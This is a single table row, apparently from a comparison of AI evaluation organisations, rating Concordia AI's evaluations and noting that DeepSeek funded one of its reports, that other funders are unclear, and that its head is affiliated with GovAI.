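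| Concordia AI evaluations | Medium | Low | Low | DeepSeek paid for one report, and the other funders are unclear. Concordia's head is a GovAI affiliate, and its tests draw heavily on international ones. |
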